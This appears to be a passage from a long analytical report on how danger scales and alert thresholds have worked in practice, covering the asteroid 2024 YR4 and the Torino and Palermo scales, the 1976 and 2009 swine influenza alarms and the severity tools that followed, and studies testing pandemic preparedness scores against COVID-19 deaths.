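The formula's background rate is a bigger problem. It implies that impacts of at least 7.8 megatons happen about once in 170 years. But *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a briefing by the NASA analyst who followed the asteroid most closely, gives an average interval of about 5,000 years for objects of this size, and the European Space Agency (ESA) also estimates a few thousand years. At one impact per 5,000 years, the asteroid's peak value would have been about +1.3, which means a threat some twenty times the background level rather than slightly below it, as the official value indicated.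 Keeping the old formula lets astronomers compare a score from 2025 with one from 2004, but the formula understates the danger from small asteroids relative to large ones.

### The triggers

Neither scale obliges a government to act. Two bodies endorsed by the United Nations in 2013 have agreed on thresholds for action. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and institutes that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to deflect one. Their thresholds appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018).

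| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning network issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any |
| Countries begin preparing on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| Space agencies start planning possible missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

SMPAG gave a reason for each threshold. It called 1 per cent a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and a figure that individuals and governments can understand. The 20-metre limit is based on the object about 18 metres across that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. Planning on the ground can wait until the probability of impact reaches 10 per cent, because by then astronomers can say roughly where the object would hit. Space missions need years of preparation, so planning for them starts at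 a lower probability.

### The first real test

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) uses interviews and about 900 emails to reconstruct what happened next. NASA commissioned this review of its own and its partners' work.

A centre at NASA, another at ESA and an Italian service called NEODyS calculated the risk separately. On 21 January their estimates were roughly 0.5, 0.99 and 0.89 per cent. The analysts met on the next two days to find out why they differed. They had weighted doubtful observations differently and made different allowances for timing errors. Each centre kept its own method, but they made their treatment of the data more alike. According to Farnocchia, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that all three should cross 1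 per cent at the same time. They did so on 27 January.

This avoided a day when the public would have heard an alert from one agency but not from another. Because the centres had consulted one another, their agreement at 1 per cent is weaker evidence than independent agreement would have been. They did not force their later figures to match, and on 18 February they gave 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 per cent.

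On 29 January the warning network notified the United Nations and the space agencies' group, and the next day the UN informed its member states. The object also appeared to meet the criteria for mission planning, since its impact probability was above 1 per cent and its most likely size was just over 50 metres. The space agencies discussed it on 5 February and decided planning a mission would be premature. They would look again in late April or early May, when the asteroid would be fading from view and astronomers would have learned all they could before its return in 2028.

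The warning trigger therefore worked as written, but the agencies set the planning trigger aside. They were entitled to do so because the thresholds are recommendations. A three-month delay also seemed to carry little risk while each week brought better data. But time might have mattered if the probability had stayed high. NASA engineers later worked out that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, though nobody could have built one that fast. The rule would be better if it accounted for how soon new observations were likely to settle the question. Instead, the agencies had to consider this themselves after the threshold had been crossed, when governments and the press were already watching.

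### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Suppose observations narrow an asteroid's possible positions on the day of a potential impact to a line 1.2 million km long, with every point equally likely, and Earth lies on that line. Earth is about 12,700 km across, so it covers roughly 1 per cent of the line, and the probability of impact is roughly 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to about 3 per cent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If further observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the probability falls to almost zero.

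A rise of this kind does not mean the probability will keep rising. When astronomers cut the line to a third of its length, Earth has a one in three chance of remaining on it, which triples the probability of impact, and a two in three chance of falling outside it, which reduces the probability to zero. These outcomes average out to the original 1 per cent. If the estimates are sound, ninety-nine out of a hundred objects that reach 1 per cent will miss, and many of them will look more dangerous before they are ruled out.

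The estimates for 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. On 4 February Farnocchia expected the probability of impact to fall below 0.1 per cent before the asteroid faded from view, but in some of his simulations it passed 20 per cent. After the peak on 18 February, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate in a day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) reported that NASA's figure was 0.28 per cent by 20 February. On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave 0.004 per cent and ruled out any significant chance of an impact over the next century.

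In March the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the asteroid's size from 40–90 metres to between 53 and 67. The telescope's measurements of the asteroid's position also affected the estimated chance that it would hit the Moon, which stood at 4.3 per cent in June 2025. That was higher than the estimated chance of its hitting Earth had ever been, but it crossed no threshold. The people who wrote the thresholds considered only impacts on Earth, and the warning network has no instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon, although debris from one could affect satellites.

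### What the public heard

NASA and ESA published the probability of impact as it changed and coordinated what they said about it. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1 per cent chance of impact is a 99 per cent chance of a miss. In January, before the probability peaked, ESA (2025) also told readers that such probabilities often rise before falling quickly to zero. Reporters still asked repeatedly why the number kept changing.

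NASA discouraged outside groups from publishing maps of where the asteroid might land, because such maps leave out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would miss Earth. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map anyway, but a newspaper redrew it to cross several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. Borzych judged the communication a success and found most of the reporting factual and not sensationalist. But NASA was in effect evaluating itself, and the review did not measure what readers understood.

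Some specialists would prefer to keep probabilities out of public warnings. In *Communications Guidelines*, Landis and Spahr (2015) passed on a recommendation that the warning network develop a new scale without probabilities. Binzel defended the existing scale in Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, explaining that a level 3 rating already implies that scientists expect further observations to bring the chance to zero. That is true, but a reader who sees a 3 on a scale of 10 is unlikely to infer it.

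### Choices in the design

Anyone who builds a scale has to decide how much information to combine in one number. The Torino level is easy to report but doesn't show whether an object is small and fairly likely to hit or large and very unlikely to. The Palermo value adds the time until impact, but it is a logarithm that few people outside the field can read. Astronomers kept both scales for different audiences and defined the triggers for action by probability, size and time, which anyone can check separately.

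They also changed who may announce a danger. In 1998 one man could announce one in an afternoon, using data that nobody else had. In 2025 the three centres checked one another's results, the network's steering committee agreed on the wording, and the UN passed it on. This took about three days, which was acceptable for an impact nearly eight years away but would be too slow for an object due next week. The raw results stayed on public websites throughout, so nobody could have used the procedure to hide them.

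The system was weakest at its low levels. A level 1 rating meant that an object deserved a closer look from specialists, but nobody was responsible for alerting those who could take one. The Goldstone radar in California might have ruled out an impact within days of the discovery, but the asteroid was in range only until about 29 December. The radar's three operators were away for the holidays, and nobody alerted them. Astronomers who study what asteroids are made of also missed the best nights for observing it, because they did not routinely check the risk lists. The warning network tested an automatic alert the following April, when another asteroid briefly reached level 1.

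### Why asteroids are an easy case

Much of this success was possible because the laws of motion are not in dispute and a few weeks of observation can usually settle whether an object will hit. Observers sent their measurements of 2024 YR4 to a common database, which published them quickly, so outsiders could repeat the official calculation. The Japanese space agency did so and got similar but slightly lower figures. *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a private group's own analysis. By contrast, a company that sets danger thresholds for its own AI models may be the only party able to run all the tests.

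Hardly anyone gains or loses money depending on the size of an asteroid risk, except the agencies and laboratories that would receive funds to deal with it. In the 1990s, critics questioned why former Cold War weapons scientists had taken a sudden interest in intercepting asteroids. The stakes would have been much larger if the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 had kept rising. It might have landed anywhere along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and a deflection that fell short could have moved the impact from one country on that line to another. The thresholds specify when to start planning a mission, but governments have not agreed on who should bear the risk of moving the impact.

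## Revising a method after false alarms: influenza pandemics

A few weeks of observation were almost certain to show whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, but influenza specialists who find a new virus can't count on getting an answer that quickly. They have no equations to predict where it will go, and manufacturers need months to make a vaccine, so a government may have to commit to a response before anyone knows whether the virus will spread or how many people it will kill. Health agencies raised the alarm over swine influenza in 1976 and again in 2009, and critics accused them of exaggerating both times. Many current methods are attempts to fix what went wrong.

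### The campaign of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one soldier died after an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine influenza in the dead soldier and three other men. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Specialists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. But by March investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere outside the camp.

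That month President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population before winter. Joseph Califano, the health secretary under Ford's successor, later asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to reconstruct the decision. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), they drew on official files and interviews with most of those involved, and found that three things had been missing.

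One thing missing was a stated probability. CDC's outside advisers on immunisation met on 10 March, and most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent. They told the two professors these figures afterwards, but nobody argued for one at the meeting. David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum meant for the president, in which he called the danger a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability and was told it was "unknown". The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return, and that projections showed it would kill a million Americans.

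Within five days, a risk thought unlikely had come to be treated as a forecast. The chance that the virus would spread had also been conflated with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg thought some advisers may have had different odds in mind for each. If an adviser put both at 2 per cent, the chance of a deadly pandemic was 1 in 2,500; at 20 per cent for both, it was 1 in 25.

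The word "unknown" caused more trouble in July, when there had been no new cases for months. Ford asked whether anything had changed, and his assistant secretary for health told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, although most specialists by then felt that the odds were dropping every week. If officials had given a figure in March, say 10 per cent, they could have reported the change by lowering it to, say, 2 per cent in July.

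The government also combined two decisions that it could have made separately. Manufacturers, who grow influenza vaccine in eggs, needed an order within about two weeks, but the decision to vaccinate 200 million people could have waited for months. Sencer presented both as a single choice, "go or no go". At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, had asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

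CDC's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. A vaccine takes two weeks to protect someone, whereas an infection causes illness within days, and air travellers could have spread the virus across the country before clinics caught up. Leading sceptics later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but nobody tested that claim, and influenza can spread widely in two months. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg proposed an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a pre-agreed size. Waiting for it would probably have led to more deaths if the virus had come back, but it would also have spared tens of millions of people a vaccine against a disease that nobody had. CDC was monitoring influenza closely enough to have had a good chance of detecting a second outbreak early.

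The third omission was a condition for stopping. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. CDC had expected such coincidental deaths. An official explained that 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, but he gave this figure only after the scare had started, when it sounded like an excuse.

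In November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal, in people who had been vaccinated. Early data suggested that their risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, eleven times that of unvaccinated people, and that their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. With more than 40 million people vaccinated, that implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. This risk would have been easy to accept in a severe pandemic, but by December doctors had found only one new human case of swine influenza that they could not trace directly to pigs, and Ford agreed to suspend the programme. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that in future health officials acting on thin evidence should decide beforehand at what points they will formally reconsider.

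No pandemic came, which was consistent with the advisers' private estimates. The risk was exaggerated after their meeting, before their advice reached the White House. If they had put their figures in writing, Mathews would have found it harder to write what he did.

Califano made a first change to the method within weeks of taking office. Ordinary influenza had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the suspended swine flu vaccine. He asked a broader panel than Sencer's whether to release the mixture, in a meeting open to the public and the television networks, and followed its advice to release it for people at high risk. Newspapers that had mocked the 1976 campaign praised how he made the decision.

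### The declaration of 2009

In April 2009 a different swine influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for pandemics, whose upper phases depended on how far a virus had spread between countries and regions. By 11 June, 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared Phase 6, a pandemic. She said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least at first, but the phase number did not indicate severity.

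Governments had tied decisions to WHO's pandemic phases. Several European countries had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers, which took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said that the plans had always assumed a severe event and that Phase 6 was meant to start them whether or not a government thought the matter urgent. The declaration therefore set off measures designed for a severe pandemic, although Phase 6 was based on how far the virus had spread.

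Two investigations published in June 2010 turned this into a scandal. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, reported to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians. He objected that WHO had changed its description of an influenza pandemic a few weeks before it declared one. Until early May 2009, its website had said that a pandemic caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then removed the phrase, and a spokeswoman called it an error. WHO insisted that its basic definition had never changed. Flynn thought the timing highly inappropriate even if WHO had meant nothing by it. The Assembly concluded that there was "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO" (PACE, 2010).

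The evidence for that charge was weaker than it looked. By April 2010 countries had reported about 18,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012 a group led by Fatimah Dawood of the CDC estimated that the pandemic killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in its first year. That is in the range of an ordinary influenza season, although far more of the dead were under 65.

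Gerd Gigerenzer, a specialist in risk communication, criticised WHO for keeping its estimate of 2 billion likely cases after a winter in which only one or two people in a thousand in Australia and New Zealand had been infected. In 2013, Maria Van Kerkhove and colleagues pooled blood surveys from 19 countries, which suggested that about a quarter of people had caught the virus. If the rest of the world was similar, about 1.6 billion people were infected, which is much closer to WHO's figure than to Gigerenzer's. WHO was roughly right about how many people would catch the virus, but governments could not use its scale to record that few of those people would be seriously ill.

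The second investigation, by the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, examined drug company payments to scientists who wrote guidance for WHO. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported that WHO guidelines published in 2004 had advised countries to consider stockpiling antiviral drugs. Fred Hayden, the scientist who wrote that advice, was being paid at the time for lectures and consultancy by Roche, which made one of the drugs. Two scientists who each wrote another annex to the guidelines had also taken fees from manufacturers. All three indicated that WHO required declarations of interest, and two had disclosed their ties in medical journals, but WHO did not include any of this in the guidelines.

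WHO also named only the chair of the 16-member Emergency Committee that advised Chan on the declaration. It said it kept the other names secret to protect the members from outside influence. The policy was hard to defend, because WHO named the members of its standing committee on vaccines, who faced the same pressures. Journalists then blamed the vaccine committee for advice it had not given.

Neither investigation showed that a payment had changed a decision. Medical Xpress (2010) noted that the BMJ article offered no direct evidence of this. Inside Story quoted an explanation that fits the facts better, from two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau: "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". Those plans dated from years of worry about H5N1, a bird influenza that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Once the 2009 virus had spread widely enough,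 the plans required no judgement about its severity.

### The review committee

WHO asked an outside committee to examine how WHO had acted. Fineberg, by then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired it. Critics doubted the committee's independence. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 members were on the roster from which WHO picks its emergency advisers. John Mackenzie, the chair of the Emergency Committee, was also one of the 29, but he resigned from the review before it finished. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) records that the committee held its hearings in public, took evidence from the BMJ's editor and from Flynn, and had full access to WHO's internal documents.

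The preliminary report by Fineberg's committee cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011). The final report upheld that verdict and found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the decisions. But the committee accepted much of the other criticism, faulting WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity, using a needlessly complicated set of phases, and keeping its advisers' names secret. WHO had already published the names in August 2010. Readers who remembered only the word "fake" were likely to miss the committee's warning that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

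### Measuring severity

The United States already had a severity scale in 2009. CDC had introduced the Pandemic Severity Index in 2007 and modeled it on hurricane categories. A pandemic's category depended on one number, the case fatality ratio, which is the share of sick people who die from the disease.

| Category | Deaths among those who fall ill | US deaths if 90 million fall ill |
|---|---|---|
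| 1 | under 0.1% | under 90,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% to under 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 |
| 4 | 1% to under 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more |

CDC advised that communities generally keep schools open in Category 1, consider closing them for up to four weeks in Categories 2 and 3, and close them for up to twelve weeks in Categories 4 and 5. The index therefore matched the response to the harm, which WHO's phases could not do.

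Its weakness was that nobody can measure the case fatality ratio well in the first weeks, when officials most need it. Suppose hospitals identify 500 patients with a new influenza and 10 of them die. The ratio is 2 per cent, or Category 5. If another 19,500 people had the illness and recovered at home, the true ratio is 0.05 per cent, or Category 1. The ratio also leaves out how easily the virus spreads. A virus that kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who fall ill will kill twice as many people as one that kills 1 in 100, if it makes twenty times as many people ill.

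CDC replaced the index in 2014 with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which scores transmissibility and clinical severity separately. Officials first give a new virus a rough rating on each, either low to moderate or moderate to high. When better data arrive, they use finer scales, from 1 to 5 for transmissibility and from 1 to 7 for severity. They base each score on several measures, so that an error in one distorts it less. For instance, they can compare deaths with hospital admissions, which doesn't require counting the sick people who stayed at home. However, the result is a point on a chart, which is harder to announce than a category.

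WHO made similar changes. In 2013 it cut the pandemic phases to four and told countries to base their measures on national risk assessments instead of the global phase. In 2017 it published a method for assessing severity with three indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, and how heavily it burdens health services and society. Each country compares its figures with its own records from earlier seasons, grades each indicator on a scale that runs up to "extraordinary", and states how confident it is. Countries can also use the method in ordinary influenza seasons to train staff and test their thresholds without a pandemic. But a country with poor records has little to compare a new virus with.

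### Scoring a virus before it spreads

All of these methods depend on counting human cases. At Fort Dix there were almost none, and the advisers had to judge what the virus might do later. CDC now uses the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) for that problem. It applies to influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people, and specialists use it to answer two questions that officials in 1976 treated as one. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* calls them "emergence", the risk that the virus could come to spread steadily from person to person, and "public health impact", how much harm it would do if it did.

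The specialists score a virus on ten criteria:

- Four concern the virus itself: changes in its genes, how well it binds to cells in the human airway, whether it passes between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it.
- Three concern its effect on people: how many already have some immunity, how severe the disease is, and how closely the virus resembles those for which vaccine candidates exist.
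- Three concern where it is found: how widely it has spread among animals, which species it infects, and how many humans have caught it.

One of the viruses CDC has assessed came from an American wigeon, a wild duck, in South Carolina. It belonged to the group of H5N1 viruses that reached the United States around the end of 2021. According to CDC's *IRAT Virus Report H5N1 clade 2.3.4.4b* (2022), specialists from CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the Agricultural Research Service each scored one to three criteria in their own field on a scale from 1 to 10. CDC averaged the scores for each criterion. For each of the two questions, emergence and impact, it then multiplied the averages by weights fixed in advance and added up the results. The virus scored 4.4 for emergence and 5.1 for impact. Avian Flu Diary (2023), a blog that follows the disease, placed it near the middle of the viruses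 CDC had assessed.

The totals differ because the same criterion can count for a lot in one question and very little in the other. In an example with invented weights, severity of disease counts for 25 per cent of the impact score and 2 per cent of the emergence score. If new evidence raised a virus's severity score from 4 to 8, its impact score would rise by 1 point and its emergence score by 0.08. CDC fixes the weights beforehand so that nobody can adjust them to suit a particular virus. The National Research Council's inference guidelines were meant to prevent similar adjustments for chemicals.

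Emergence scores rank viruses against one another so that officials can decide which ones most need a vaccine candidate or closer study. The scores are not probabilities, so a 4.4 does not mean a 44 per cent chance of a pandemic. They also can't show which virus will start the next pandemic, or when. Averaging hides disagreement between experts, since two scores of 5 have the same average as a 2 and an 8.

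H5N1 later spread to American dairy cattle and infected farm workers. CDC (2024) assessed a virus from a patient in Texas and rated it a "moderate risk" for both emergence and impact. The specialists had submitted their scores on 26 June, before further human cases turned up in Colorado. CDC (2025) gave the same rating in May to two more H5N1 viruses, representing the two main groups then circulating in American animals. FERN's *Risk assessment validates ongoing U.S. response to H5N1 virus, says CDC* reported that the agency meanwhile described the risk to the general public as low. The two statements are compatible, though they may seem contradictory, because the low rating describes what the virus is doing now and the moderate rating describes what it might become.

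CDC added in both years that the results "validate the proactive, coordinated U.S. government response". That is a weak inference. CDC was judging its own response by its own score, and a "moderate" rating triggers no particular action, so it is hard to see which score would have counted against the response.

### Emergencies that are declared or not

In addition to its influenza scales, WHO has a legal procedure for raising the alarm about outbreaks of any kind. Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007 and binding on nearly every country, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an Emergency Committee. The first declaration was for the 2009 influenza pandemic. For years an emergency of this kind was the only level of alert in the regulations.

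COVID-19 showed the drawback of having only one level of alert. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. It met again on 30 January, when WHO knew of about 7,800 cases, 82 of them outside China, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus then declared an emergency. Many governments did little for weeks afterwards. On 11 March he called the outbreak a pandemic, and that word got far more attention than the declaration, although it had no legal meaning under the regulations. An intermediate alert on 23 January would have gained a week at most. More time was lost after the declaration, and an intermediate level probably would not have prevented this, since governments were free to ignore even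 a declared emergency.

Member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the director-general must find that an emergency comes from a communicable disease and meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
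- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The second and third conditions address the complaint of 2009, because wide spread alone is no longer enough. But none of the four conditions has a numerical threshold, and "high risk" leaves the director-general and the committee as much room for judgement as before. The new level sits above the old one. Negotiators dropped a proposal for an early alert below the old level, which was closer to what the committee had asked for in January 2020.

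### Which repair answered which failure

| Failure | Repair | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1976: officials merged the chance of spread with the chance of severe disease | Separate IRAT scores for emergence and impact | A probability |
| 1976: officials treated a possible pandemic as another 1918 | The severity index of 2007 | Reliable fatality figures in the first weeks |
| 2009: the top phase depended on spread alone | The US framework of 2014 and WHO's severity indicators of 2017 | Good records in many countries |
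| 2009: a global declaration set off national plans | National risk assessments, from 2013 | A guarantee that governments will make them |
| 2009: WHO kept its advisers' names secret | Publication of the names, from 2010 | Agreement on which ties should exclude an expert |
| 2020: an outbreak was an emergency or it was not | The "pandemic emergency" level | An earlier, lower alert |

Governments have also learned to separate making a vaccine from giving it. In 2024 the United States paid a manufacturer to put about 4.8 million doses of H5 vaccine into vials, and left open whether anyone would receive them. Sencer's staff had dismissed this kind of stockpiling in an afternoon. Finland began offering a similar vaccine in the summer of 2024 to people who worked with animals. Alexander's other question, what evidence should move a government from storing a vaccine to using it, still has no agreed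 answer, and no IRAT score automatically triggers vaccination.

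## Checking preparedness scores against what happened

Preparedness scores rate how well a country could prevent, detect and control an outbreak, whereas influenza scoring tools rate the virus itself. Two preparedness scores were in wide use when COVID-19 arrived, so researchers could compare them with the number of people who fell ill and died, a check that few assessments of catastrophic risk ever get.

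### How the two scores work

WHO launched the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review, after the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in west Africa. A country first evaluates itself, then outside experts visit to go through its answers. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, by Maruta and Moyo (2022), the review covers 19 areas. The experts grade each indicator from 1 to 5 and suggest improvements, and more than 60 countries have since written national action plans.

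The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries, whether or not they want to take part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, first published it in October 2019 with Johns Hopkins University and the research arm of *The Economist*. Analysts answer a fixed set of questions from public documents and combine the answers into 37 indicators, six categories and an overall score from 0 to 100. Five of the categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers political and social conditions that make a country vulnerable, such as ineffective government. In the 2021 edition, scores ran from 16.0 to 75.9, and the United States came first.

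Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the two scores largely agree, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That makes it less likely that either score is arbitrary, but both could still be measuring the wrong thing.

The index had also matched outcomes for ordinary disease. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reported that the share of deaths due to communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for every 10 extra points on the index. But rich countries have fewer such deaths anyway, and governments have to do different things in a pandemic.

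### Why prepared countries seemed to do worse

In the first comparisons with COVID-19, countries with better scores unexpectedly had, if anything, more deaths. Haider and colleagues found weak positive correlations between scores and reported deaths per million people up to July 2020, 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE.

Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries count more of their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official figures with modelled estimates of the true totals for 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. At those rates, two countries that each lost 1,000 people per million would report 750 and 90 deaths per million, and the death rate would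 appear about eight times as high in the country with better records.

Age distorts the comparison too. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and countries that score well tend to have older populations.

The result also depends on when the scores are compared with death rates. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

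### Two larger tests

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) was the largest early test to deal with these problems. It covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and used estimates of all infections, including unreported ones. It separated the infection rate from the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who died) because a government might be good at stopping the virus but bad at treating patients, or the reverse.

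The researchers first adjusted each country's infection and death figures for factors its leaders could do little about during the pandemic. For infections, these included altitude, population density, season and national income. For deaths, they included age, obesity, smoking and air pollution. The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences between countries were correlated with any of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

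Neither the index nor the JEE, nor any of their separate parts, was meaningfully associated with infections or the fatality ratio. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Trust tracked infections more closely than preparedness scores did. Countries where more people said they trusted the government had fewer infections, and the link with trust between people was even stronger. If these associations were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 13 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented 40 per cent.

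These percentages do not establish cause, and Bollyky and colleagues wrote that they had not designed the study to do so. Low trust between people is associated with income inequality and corruption, so trust may be a proxy for either. Trust was not associated with the fatality ratio, and about 60 per cent of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained after the adjustments.

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. To account for differences in age between populations, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. A country with 30,000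 excess deaths that would have had 20,000 deaths at American rates has a ratio of 1.5.

The index had a slight positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11) before the researchers adjusted for age, and a negative one (−0.39) afterwards. Among countries with the same income per person, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. In the example, that means a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.5, or 4,200 fewer deaths.

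The result is fragile. The association disappeared when they replaced their source of excess deaths with estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. Because testing 57 measures makes some chance findings likely, they also set a strict significance threshold of 0.0009. The overall index missed it, with an income-adjusted p-value of 0.0015, and prevention, detection and response missed it by more. Yet the paper's confidence intervals, which supposedly include the same correction, exclude zero for all four, which is hard to reconcile with the p-values. The risk environment met the threshold and had an interval that excluded zero, and it was the only category whose association survived the change of source.

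The research team came from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website, so some of its members were evaluating their own organisation's work. However, they reported the failed check in the paper's abstract, which suggests they were not trying to hide it.

### Why the results differ

Both studies allowed for age and unreported deaths, so that can't explain why they disagree. Both also relied on estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle.

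One difference is what they measured. Excess deaths reflect how many people were infected, how well they were treated, and how many people died because they could not get care for other illnesses. A country that did slightly better on all three could stand out in excess deaths but not on any one of them.

The two studies also adjusted for different things. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income and age, while Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for obesity, smoking and air pollution. A country with capable health agencies may have less of all three, so adjusting for them could remove some of the benefit the index is supposed to detect.

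The source of the death figures may matter most. Many countries do not register every death, so statisticians estimate the total with a model that uses other facts about the country. If the model assumes that weak states had many uncounted deaths, an index that gives weak states low scores will look accurate. Ledesma and colleagues argued that the alternative estimates have the opposite fault because they rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which poorer countries undercount. In 2024 they again found lower death rates in better-prepared countries, but they still used the Seattle institute's estimates, so the finding can't settle the dispute.

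Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of this difficulty by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death counts from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group.

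For example, suppose excess mortality had been 5 per cent in every advanced economy and 15 per cent in every emerging one, whatever its score. The advanced economies in the study scored 58 on average and the emerging ones 47, so a line fitted to all the countries together would show mortality falling as scores rose, even though a higher score made no difference to any of them.

Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Countries with complete death records are also richer than most. Still, the finding fits the 2023 study, where the risk environment had the clearest link with deaths. Countries that score well on the index seem to be prosperous and well governed. Nobody has yet shown that raising a country's score on laboratories or emergency plans, without changing its wealth or politics, would save lives in a pandemic.

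A preparedness score that counts laboratories and plans doesn't measure whether leaders will use them. The United States, for example, had the highest score of any country, but only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blamed differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages.

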